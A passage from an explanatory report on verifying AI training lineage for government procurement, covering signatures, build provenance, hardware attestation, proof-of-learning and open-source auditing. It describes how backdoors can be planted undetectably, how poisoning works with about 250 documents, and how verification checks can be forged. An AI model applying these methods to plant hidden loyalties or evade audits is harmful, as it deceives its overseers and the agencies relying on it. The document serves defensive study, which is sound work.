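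A signature deals with that problem. The contractor uses a private key to produce the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that hash. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

Large models come as many files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a signing tool for them in 2025. The tool hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. By default it uses Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an account, such as an email address or an automated job, and records the signature in a public log. A company can search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. A valid signature shows the agency that nobody has changed the model since the signer released it, but not how the signer made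 it.

Approving a system by how it was made requires someone to record each step and link the records. In in-toto, an open framework for software supply chains, the project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a link, which contains the hashes of the inputs, the command they ran and the hashes of the outputs. A checker confirms that the right people signed and that the output hashes from one step match the input hashes of the next. If someone adds a thousand examples to the assistant's training text after the contractor has generated and hashed it, the hash recorded at fine-tuning will not match and the check will fail. The check will not detect the extra examples if they were added before anyone computed the first hash.

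The people who sign the links may also lie. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an OpenSSF standard that began at Google, grades build records by how hard they are to falsify. At Level 1, a provenance record exists, but the producer can easily forge it. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of reach of the people running the builds. Under Level 3, a dishonest engineer at the contractor could still choose bad inputs but would have trouble falsifying the record of that choice.

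SLSA was designed for ordinary software, which a company can often build in minutes. A training run takes longer and has far more inputs. Banerjee and Aarne say a developer would have to record the address and time of collection for every web page, every filter applied to the data, and the model that generated each sample of synthetic text. They also want the developer to keep the data on storage that nobody can overwrite, and to require more than one person to approve any change.

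The weights are harder to track because they change at every training step, so they have no fixed hash to compare with. Banerjee and Aarne consider saving a snapshot at each step, along with the data and settings that produced it, but expect storage to become a major bottleneck. As a rough estimate, a snapshot of a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight takes up two terabytes, so 100,000 steps would fill 200 petabytes, not counting the data and settings.

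An AI bill of materials gathers such records into one document, like a manufacturer's list of the parts in a machine. The US Army asked industry about the idea in November 2023 for Project Linchpin, its programme for acquiring AI. A bill of materials that the contractor filled in honestly would have shown whether a DeepSeek model wrote the training text, which was one of the agency's earlier questions.

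*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains why an AI bill of materials is weaker than one for ordinary software. A sceptic can in principle rebuild a program from its listed parts and compare the result with the original. Retraining a large model costs too much, and even with the same code and data it generally produces different weights. Even if a developer publishes everything, outsiders still cannot confirm that the published data produced the published weights.

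### Accrediting the whole production line

Another approach is to approve the factory, as the Pentagon has tried to do with computer chips. A buyer cannot fully inspect a finished chip with billions of transistors, and a hidden circuit could stay inactive until it receives a rare signal, much like a backdoor in an AI model.

The Trusted Foundry programme began in 2004, when the Pentagon and the NSA contracted with IBM for access to its American chip plants, reportedly for about $600 million over ten years. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, later accredited dozens of other companies for stages of production such as design, fabrication, packaging and testing. Accreditation covered the site, the staff and the custody of designs and chips between stages. A weapons programme could therefore order a chip that only accredited companies had handled.

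The programme gave the military a dependable source of custom chips in small batches, which commercial plants have little reason to make. It is hard to say whether it kept out any malicious circuits, since success would leave no trace. The *New York Times* reported in 2009 that only about 2% of the more than $3.5 billion of chips bought each year for military equipment came from such secure facilities.

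It also left the Pentagon dependent on one company for advanced chips. In 2015 IBM handed its chip business to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investor, and the Government Accountability Office warned that future access was uncertain. GlobalFoundries gave up on the most advanced generation of chips in 2018. By 2020 Pentagon officials were promoting a "zero trust" approach, in which engineers test and measure chips wherever they come from.

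An accredited production line for AI would face similar problems. Governments buy a small share of what AI companies sell, so they would have limited power to make a developer change how it collects data and trains models. The accreditation would also have to cover data vendors and the makers of any model that generated training text. AI models are also replaced quickly. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the public release of GPT-5.6, whereas chip designs can stay in a weapon for decades. An accreditor could approve the organisation and its methods once instead of reviewing each model, but it would then know little about any particular training run.

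### Attesting the run with hardware

The computer that carried out a particular run could provide evidence about it. Aguirre, of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and Millet, of the start-up Mithril Security, describe a proof of concept called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers.

When the server starts, the system hashes the firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and critical system files. It stores these hashes in the TPM's registers, where later software can add entries but cannot erase earlier ones. The system then adds hashes of the training code and data and, after training, a hash of the finished weights. The TPM signs the whole set. A verifier who knows what the hashes should be can see that this software, running on this data, produced these weights. If anyone altered the operating system or added a data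 file, the hashes would differ.

AICert works only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with data publicly available online. When Aguirre and Millet published it, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested how well it would withstand attack. The cloud provider's software supplies the virtual TPM that AICert uses, so a verifier has to trust the provider.

The restriction to fine-tuning matters less for the document assistant than it might seem, because fine-tuning is the contractor's own step and the last one in training, where Banerjee expects an attack to have the best chance of lasting. An attestation of that step would rule out a secret addition to the declared training text, unless the attacker could defeat the TPM.

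An AICert certificate would not rule out a fault in the declared text. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they later acknowledge that the project has not yet addressed poisoned models and datasets. The later statement is correct. If the second model's text contains a hundred summaries that flatter one bidder, AICert will still produce a valid certificate for the weights trained on them.

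### Re-running parts of the training

A developer could also keep enough records of a training run for someone else to repeat parts of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed such a scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* for ownership disputes, in which a company must show that it trained a model and did not steal it.

During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. It also records the settings, the data used between checkpoints and a signature of that data. It encrypts the package so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier later loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed and compares the result with the next checkpoint. To save money, it repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most, on the theory that forged checkpoints would tend to show large jumps.

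The verifier cannot expect an exact match. Chips that do many sums in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and because they round as they go, the results differ in the last digits. Each training step builds on the one before, so the differences grow. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. When they repeated a whole run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the result was 0.955 from the original. When they repeated a single step, the distance was about 0.001. Using only deterministic operations reduced the distance for the whole run to 0.569, but slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

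The scheme therefore checks short stretches of training and accepts any result within a set tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included several of the original designers, showed how a forger could exploit both features. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for the noise in honest training, but nobody can model that noise precisely enough to say how wide, so a forger can hide false steps within it. The verifier also predictably checks the largest jumps, so a forger can steer it towards stretches that will pass. The paper concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

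An approving body also has reason to be cautious because proof-of-learning is designed to stop a thief who wants to spend less on computing than the real owner did. It may not stop a foreign intelligence service, which would gladly spend more to get a model loyal to it into a ministry.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address this harder problem, which they call proof-of-training-data. The verifier should detect when a developer trains on one dataset and declares another, even if the developer has ample computing power. The developer provides a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier then has four tools.

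Training normally starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and both depend on a number called a seed. Here the developer must compute the seed from the hashes of all the data, plus a short random number, so changing one bit of one document changes the starting weights and the whole order. This makes it impractical to finish training and then construct an innocent-looking dataset that would have led to the same weights.

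Next, the verifier checks whether each checkpoint shows signs of having learned from the data declared for it. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on comparable text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document *d* and weights *W* as

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out data − loss on *d*,

where loss is the model's prediction error. M should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on *d*, then fade slowly. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the declared data, the jump is missing or too small.

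The verifier also looks for unusually large changes in the weights between neighbouring checkpoints, and re-runs any stretch of training that looks suspicious. Re-running is the most reliable check, but it takes by far the most compute. Without re-running, the new tests take about 1.3% of the compute used in the original training if the verifier samples 1% of the data.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and on published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have up to a billion. They could detect two training runs spliced together, intermediate checkpoints that someone had calculated instead of producing them by training, and the omission of 5% of the declared data.

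Undeclared additions were harder to detect. The memorisation test missed them because a verifier cannot test how well the model remembers a document the verifier doesn't know about. When the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of the run, or 5% of computer code, the weights moved by a suspicious amount, and re-running the stretch confirmed the addition. But they say that a modest addition within a few stretches would escape detection, and that the method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors. If only one of the 18 stretches in their GPT-2 run contained an addition, a verifier who re-ran three at random would have a one in six chance of picking it.

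A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor, so this method is worst at catching the attack that most concerns a government. *Training Witnesses* (2026) argues that statistical methods in general share this weakness, since a model can show every sign of having learned the declared data and also have learned something else. The method of Choi and colleagues also does not apply to reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts, so the data does not exist when the developer computes the seed.

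The verifier also has to see the developer's data and weights, which few companies would hand over. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a separate computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The developer loads the files onto the cluster, and the verifier, who holds only hashes of them, gets the result of the check.

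### Removing the tolerance

Much of the opportunity for forgery comes from the tolerance, so making training exactly repeatable would help. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did this across three types of Nvidia chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer calculates in higher precision than the model needs and then rounds, which removes most small differences between chips. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the developer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. An auditor using a different type of chip got exactly the same weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

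If training could be repeated exactly, an auditor who re-ran any part of it would detect even one extra document in that part. But the auditor would have to pay for the whole run again to check all of it. That could be affordable for the assistant's fine-tuning. For a frontier base model, Choi and colleagues point out that a government would need to spend as much on computing for its audits as all AI developers combined.

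Cryptography might avoid the repetition. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, and checking the proof takes little work. One design in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), called ZkAudit, would suit an approving body well. The developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about either, with a proof for each answer. An agency could ask whether a particular bidder's name is in the data without seeing the data.

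The survey describes proofs of training as prototypes because they take so much computation. *Training Witnesses* cites a method that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update of a trillion-weight model would take roughly a day, and training needs many thousands of updates. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) treats hardware attestation as a complement where proofs take too much computation or are incomplete.

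In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. Proving took 131 seconds for the operations the paper covered in a 13-billion-weight model. This is useful for testing a secret model, but it does not show where the weights came from.

### What developers use at frontier scale

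Signatures are already in commercial use. Nvidia, for example, has signed the models in its own catalogue since 2025. No developer is publicly known to have used proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data or a zero-knowledge proof of training on a frontier model. Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on four chips, whereas a frontier developer uses tens or hundreds of thousands. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed scaling proof-of-learning and making it resistant to attack as unsolved problems.

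Researchers who study AI treaties have examined verification on that scale most closely, because a state would want to check a rival's data centres without seeing its secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider features built into AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that compare power use with the work declared. They expect that cheats could get around all of these until engineers make substantial progress, and note that many of the devices do not exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort.

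A domestic approver's job is easier in some respects than a treaty inspector's because it can require access by contract and prosecute fraud. But it needs the same tools to tell whether a huge training run used only the declared data, and nobody can sell it those tools yet.

A longer chain of models is also more likely to be rejected, even when every proof in it is honest. Jia and colleagues require a model that starts from somebody else's weights to come with a proof for those weights too, and the verifier's chance of accepting the whole chain is the chances for each proof multiplied together. If an honest developer's proof passes 95% of the time, a chain of five honest proofs passes about 77% of the time. The document assistant would fail sooner, because the publisher of its base model has no proof to offer.

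### Three levels of developer security

Without proofs, the value of a lineage record depends on how well the developer protects its own systems. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), distinguishes three levels, Plans A, B and C. He meant them as a guide for researchers and describes the piece as a rough note, but an approver can also use them to assess a developer's documents.

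Under Plan A, the developer keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and audits the finished model for hidden aims. An approver can then treat the record as complete and search it for the approver's own name or the names of bidders. If a fault turns up later, investigators can look for its source.

Even then, Davidson suggests, an attacker who gets hold of the weights midway through training could fine-tune a copy to be secretly loyal, calculate how its weights differ from the original's, and search for innocent-looking data that pushes the original in the same direction. He offers this as a possibility to investigate, not a demonstrated attack. If it works, the record would contain every poisoned document, but none would look suspicious.

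Under Plan B, the developer protects the deployed weights and audits the model but does not track all the data. The approver can assume that the auditors examined the same model that is in use, so their findings apply to it. The list of training data is only the developer's account. Finding nothing suspicious in it means little, since an attacker would have left out the poisoned documents.

Under Plan C, the developer only audits the model, so the agency may not be using the model that the test report describes. Davidson thinks an attacker would hardly bother with poisoned data, because it would be easier to replace the deployed model with an unaudited one loyal to the attacker. He suspects that frontier companies are at this level now. He expects that Plan A will probably be in place by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because very capable AI could help with the engineering.

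An agency that holds the weights doesn't have to wait for the developer. It can store the hash of the version it tested and regularly compare it with the hash of the version on the server. Banerjee and Aarne suggest doing this through hardware, so that a compromised server cannot just report the expected hash, and requiring several people to approve any replacement. They also warn that an attacker could put a backdoor's trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, without changing the weights. The agency should therefore hash the system prompt too. With these checks, the document assistant would have the protection of Plan B after delivery, regardless of the contractor's own security. An agency that uses a model through a company's online service has to trust the company about which weights it is running.

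### How a lineage record can mislead

A developer can conceal which base model it used. In 2024 a group of students, mostly from Stanford, released Llama 3-V, a model that could interpret images, and said they had built it on Meta's Llama 3. It was largely a copy of a model from Tsinghua University and a Chinese company, ModelBest. The strongest clue was that Llama 3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo strips and made the same mistakes as the Chinese model, which had learned to read them from unpublished data. Two of the students apologised and took Llama 3-V down. The copying came to light because an outsider compared the two public projects and alerted the Chinese team, which then confirmed it. Far fewer people would see a government assistant that a contractor had secretly built on a banned base model, so an outsider would be less likely to notice.

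Such a contractor could present the borrowed weights as a random starting point. Jia and colleagues offer a partial answer. Freshly initialised weights follow a known statistical pattern, which training soon disturbs. In their tests on two image classifiers, a standard statistical test detected the change after an average of seven training steps for the first and one for the second. But the check needs the starting weights, so it works only where the developer has kept a full transcript.

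Gaps in the records are more common than lies and harder to judge. A data broker may have thrown away its prompts, or a web page may have changed since the publisher collected it. In-toto can detect a missing step only if the layout requires that step, and the contractor normally writes the layout. A contractor that ran a second, unrecorded round of fine-tuning could list only the final weights and describe them as the product of the first round. The agency could reduce this risk by writing the list of required steps itself and by not assuming that an unrecorded step never happened. Even a complete record would not help if the problem was in the declared training text, for example if the second model passed on a hidden trait through text that looked harmless.

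The record can also be wrong even if everyone who signed it was honest. In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds installed backdoored updates to Orion, its network monitoring program. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had placed a program on the company's build server. When a new version of Orion started compiling, this program replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original after the compiler finished. A programmer who checked the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

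SolarWinds then signed the update with its genuine certificate. About 18,000 customers received it, and the attackers went on to break into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security firm FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network. The signature was valid the whole time and correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds.

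Linked records might have helped, depending on where they were made. A hash of the source code taken before the build would have matched the clean file. To catch the swap, a trusted recorder would have had to hash the file as the compiler read it, on a machine the attackers did not control. A fine-tuning run has the same weak point, because the text the script loads may differ from the approved training text on the disk.

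SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results, so that an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way. The document assistant's contractor would struggle to do this. Without something like the exact replication of Srivastava and colleagues, two fine-tuning runs would produce different weights even if nobody had interfered, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

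## Open-source auditing

An agency that relies on a lineage record has to trust whoever signed it. If a developer publishes the materials themselves, outsiders can check them, including rivals with a motive to find faults. This is how the copying behind Llama 3-V was discovered. But what outsiders can check depends on how much is published, and developers use "open" for very different amounts of material.

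### Degrees of openness

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes closed-weight, open-weight and open-source models. Customers can access a closed-weight model only through an online interface. The developer of an open-weight model releases the trained weights, and the developer of an open-source model also releases the training data and code. An approving body needs finer categories, because a developer may release code without data, or data without enough instructions to repeat the training.

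| What the developer publishes | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | How the model responds to any chosen input, and its internal activity as it responds | Everything about how the developer made it |
| Weights and code | Also what the software around the model does, and which training method the developer describes | What the training data contained |
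| Training data as well | Also whether the data contains a given name, phrase or pattern | That the developer trained on this data and nothing else |
| A recipe complete enough to retrain | Also whether repeating the training, or part of it, gives a similar model | That no hidden behaviour is too rare for the comparison to show |

Even the weights alone are a gain over an online service, because the agency can run the model out of the developer's reach.

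An AI system's code includes training code, which produces the model, and inference code, which runs the finished model. Meta released LLaMA's weights and inference code in February 2023, according to Down To Earth's *What is open‑source AI?*. A reviewer can read inference code like any other software. Training code may not reveal what data the model was trained on, since a script that loads a folder of documents looks the same whatever is in the folder.

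A model can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI without releasing all its training data. The Initiative is a non-profit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Down To Earth describes training data as a key element of the AI definition, but the text itself, from October 2024, is looser. It requires developers to describe all the training data in detail and list where to get any data that others can obtain, but lets them withhold data they cannot share. An agency could therefore buy an "open source" model and be unable to search some of its training data.

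K2 Horizon, which the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM released on 3 September 2026, belongs in the last row of the table. Its six models range from one small enough for a smartwatch to one with 375 billion weights. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* lists weights, training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints in the release. An outsider can use the checkpoints to re-run single stretches of the training instead of paying for the whole run.

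Repeating a whole training run is affordable only for small models. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a model comparable to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B on a consumer graphics card for no more than $5,090. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, designed its latest fully open suite, described in *Introducing Olmicro*, for researchers with modest computers, and the largest model in the suite has 2.7 billion weights. Very few institutions could retrain the 375-billion-weight K2 Horizon. Those that did would still get different weights, so they would have to compare how the two models behave. If the published model favoured a certain bidder and the retrained one didn't, the published recipe would be incomplete. The comparison would probably miss a backdoor with a narrow trigger.

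A fully documented model can also depend on models that are partly or wholly closed. *Open and Shut*, an essay that praises Ai2's Olmo models for documenting all their data, points out that the Olmo team generated some of the mathematical training text with Qwen, whose training data is not public, and used reasoning examples from GPT-4, which is entirely closed. Outsiders can read the text those models wrote but cannot inspect the models themselves. The agency has the same difficulty with the second model behind its document assistant.

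### Should governments require openness?

In February 2025 a new group, the Open-Source AI Foundation, began a $10 million campaign to end closed-source AI contracts in civilian agencies. *O-SAIF pushes for open-source government AI* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the group wants a law that would let the public audit any AI system a civilian agency uses.

Its supporters argue mainly from accountability. Joe Merrill, the head of OpenTeams, says that public scrutiny of models and training data prevents hidden biases and vulnerabilities, and he wants agencies to terminate all their contracts for closed systems at once. Brittany Kaiser, who chairs the foundation, objects to giving closed systems access to government infrastructure because outsiders can't see how they use data. Several supporters run companies that work with open-source software and would gain from such a law. *Open and Shut* goes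 further and argues for banning closed-weight models, on the grounds that OpenAI and Anthropic could accumulate too much power.

Cost is one reason to hesitate. A developer that publishes everything gives away much of what it would otherwise sell, so somebody else has to pay for the training. In the United States, taxpayers have paid part of this. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million to build open AI infrastructure for science, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). Tyler Lindholm, a director of the foundation and former Wyoming legislator, replies that closed contracts are the real waste because they leave agencies dependent on one vendor. He may be right in the long run, but a fair comparison would include the cost of the staff an agency needs to run and check its own model.

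Vendors can also object that publication helps attackers, who can study the weights offline until they find inputs that defeat the safeguards. Travis Oliphant, a software developer who supports the campaign, answers that open-source AI lets people identify attacks and fix them. That is often true of ordinary software, though repairing a model may mean retraining it. The vendors' objection is weaker when the concern is integrity, because the person the agency worries about may work for the developer and already have the weights.

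Fully open models have also been less capable than the best closed ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its 32-billion-weight base model as the best fully open model of that size. On the developers' own tests, it comes within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and coding. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, places it behind the top frontier models and says its value lies in its transparency. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that K2 Horizon shows a model can be both open and competitive. An agency may not need the best model to sort documents, but Merrill's demand, taken literally, would end civilian agencies' use of ChatGPT.

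Publishing a model's weights can also help adversaries, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. In testimony to a congressional committee, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, said he expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever careful firms and regulators do, because developers around the world quickly publish comparable models (Fist, 2025). He would rather have American companies warn the government early about new hacking abilities, so that operators can patch critical systems first. His argument is fair for models already behind the frontier, but less persuasive for a model that can do something no published model can.

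Fist also notes that many capable open-weight models are Chinese, and warns that developers can give models "backdoors that we have no good way of detecting". A rule that required only open weights might push agencies towards the suppliers that DHS is trying to exclude. In Gülen's account, the campaign's supporters don't discuss this problem. To address it, Fist proposes public prize money for American open models, which developers would receive only if they published their work.

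An agency could avoid part of this dispute by making the developer show everything to a few vetted inspectors sworn to secrecy. Adversaries would get nothing, but the agency would lose the outsiders who sometimes notice what official inspectors miss. Requiring full publication seems reasonable for an assistant that reads tenders, where modest models are probably good enough. Requiring it for every civilian contract is harder to defend, and the benefit depends on what people can find in the published materials.

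### Undetectable backdoors

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which the US tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but its developer can make any fraudulent return pass with a slight change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", and sells this service to tax evaders.

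Two years earlier, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had proved that a developer can hide such a backdoor from any practical test. Honest training produces a classifier *h*, a model that answers yes or no. The dishonest developer instead produces a classifier *h′* and a secret key, which lets the developer slightly change any input so that *h′* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time doesn't become impractically long as the model grows, can tell *h′* from *h*.

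The first result concerns a black-box examiner, who can only submit inputs and read the answers. It holds for any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography depends on that assumption. The developer adds a small circuit that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest and changes the answer if the signature is valid. An examiner would have to forge a signature to trigger the circuit by trial and error. An examiner with the weights might notice the circuit, because this construction isn't designed to hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

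The second result concerns a white-box examiner, who has all the weights and the training data. It is much more surprising but covers far fewer models. The main example is a network with a single hidden layer, whose answer is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)).

The lists of numbers *g*ᵢ are random and stay fixed during training, which sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. The dishonest developer draws the *g*ᵢ from a distribution that looks random but hides a key *k*, such that *g*ᵢ·*k* is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This changes the sign of each term, and therefore of the sum, which flips the answer.

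An examiner would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors to tell these numbers from honestly generated random ones. Mathematicians have shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers depends on those lattice problems being hard. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a second construction for another one-layer network, which assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

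The developer in the white-box result runs the right algorithm on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a complete published recipe would look correct. To prevent this, someone else could supply the randomness, or the developer could prove that it was honestly drawn. Choi and colleagues require the seed to come from hashes of the training data, which would leave the developer much less room to cheat.

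None of this proves that anyone can hide a backdoor in the weights of a current large language model from every efficient examiner. Those models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, including the first. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. The backdoor also only flips a yes-or-no answer, which is very different from giving a model a loyalty that makes it slant summaries.

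The 2022 proof also did not show that having the key gives an advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better. The paper's own construction corrects this and works for networks of many layers, and even unlimited computing power would hardly help an examiner tell the backdoored model from an honest one. But the first layer must again be random and untrained, and the later layers must obey limits on how much they stretch or compress differences between inputs. The backdoor also has a different effect, which is to let the developer find two different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. The paper describes other researchers' 2024 extension to some language models as far from practical.

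### Who can hide a backdoor this well

The cryptographic constructions all need control over the random numbers or the weights, and an outsider who plants poisoned text has neither. Kaneko (2026) proves in the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference in access matters.

Suppose an attacker teaches a model to recognise a trigger through labelled examples alone. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training process and learn the rule for what counts as a trigger about as well as the model did. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the model, so the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender succeeded together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, and neither did better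 than chance when it amounted to a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof depends on labelled examples, but an agency that suspects a backdoor normally has no examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights doesn't supply them. The proof is most useful after an incident, when investigators have a few inputs that set off the bad behaviour and want to know what else would. It gives no protection against a developer's own staff, who can write a trigger directly into the weights, as Draguns and others did in 2024.

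### Removing what nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues ask whether a user could remove a backdoor without finding it, much as people wash their hands without looking for germs. Their example is a program *P* that adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and uses *P* to compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, then the sum of the two results. The *u* cancels out, so the final result should be *x* + *y*. Because *P* receives only scrambled inputs, an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer for one particular *x* and *y*. The chance that at least one of the three calls goes wrong is at most about 45%. Since this is below half, the user can repeat the procedure and take the majority answer.

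They prove that similar methods work for some machine-learning tasks, including those where the true answer is close to a linear function or a polynomial of the input, and they call these results preliminary evidence. The method doesn't require access to the weights or an honest model, but it does assume a lot about the task. Nobody knows how to scramble a tender document, have a model summarise the scrambled pieces and then recover a summary of the original.

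Simpler cleaning methods have weaknesses too. An agency could fine-tune a downloaded model to try to disrupt anything hidden in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a developer can rewrite any network so that fine-tuning doesn't change it, although an agency would surely become suspicious if its fine-tuning had no effect. They also analyse averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's, and an attacker who knows about the defence can use larger ones.

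The 2022 black-box result gives an approving body a reason to demand the weights, because questions and answers alone can never rule out a signature-based trigger, but the white-box result from the same year is a reason not to treat the weights as sufficient. Tests of the finished model are needed to show how well examiners do in practice with real models.

### Searching for 250 documents

A fault may not be visible in the weights, but the agency can also look for it in the training data if the developer has published that data. Deliberate poisoning is hard to find this way because an attacker needs only a small amount of poisoned data.

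In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). They wanted each model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

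Poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison.

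Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. For that experiment they resumed training Pythia, an older open model, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They could do this only because Pythia's developers had published everything needed. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that the models complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

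Gibberish and a change of language are easy to teach and measure. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in certain situations, might need more poisoned documents. They did not test whether backdoors from pre-training would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion weights, and the largest K2 Horizon model has almost thirty times as many. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, which may be true, but the experiments did not test models as large as that one.

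Even so, reading a random sample would probably miss the poisoned documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-weight model learned from about 260 million documents. A team that read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Attackers also have plenty of opportunity to plant such documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of Dolma, the dataset behind the early Olmo models.

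A computer can search all the documents, but it needs something to search for. The agency could look for every mention of the bidders it deals with, or for phrases that are often followed by strange text. The second search might well have caught the gibberish attack. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement advertises full traceability back to the training data, so a user who receives a suspicious answer can look for the documents behind it. Tracing helps to explain a fault that has already appeared, but it is much less help in finding a trigger nobody has seen, and some triggers may not be in the data at all. Souly and colleagues mention work by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a secret response to a prompt although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training text.

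### XZ Utils: open code that nobody compared

The best-documented failure of open review involved XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in almost every version of Linux. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the tools. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

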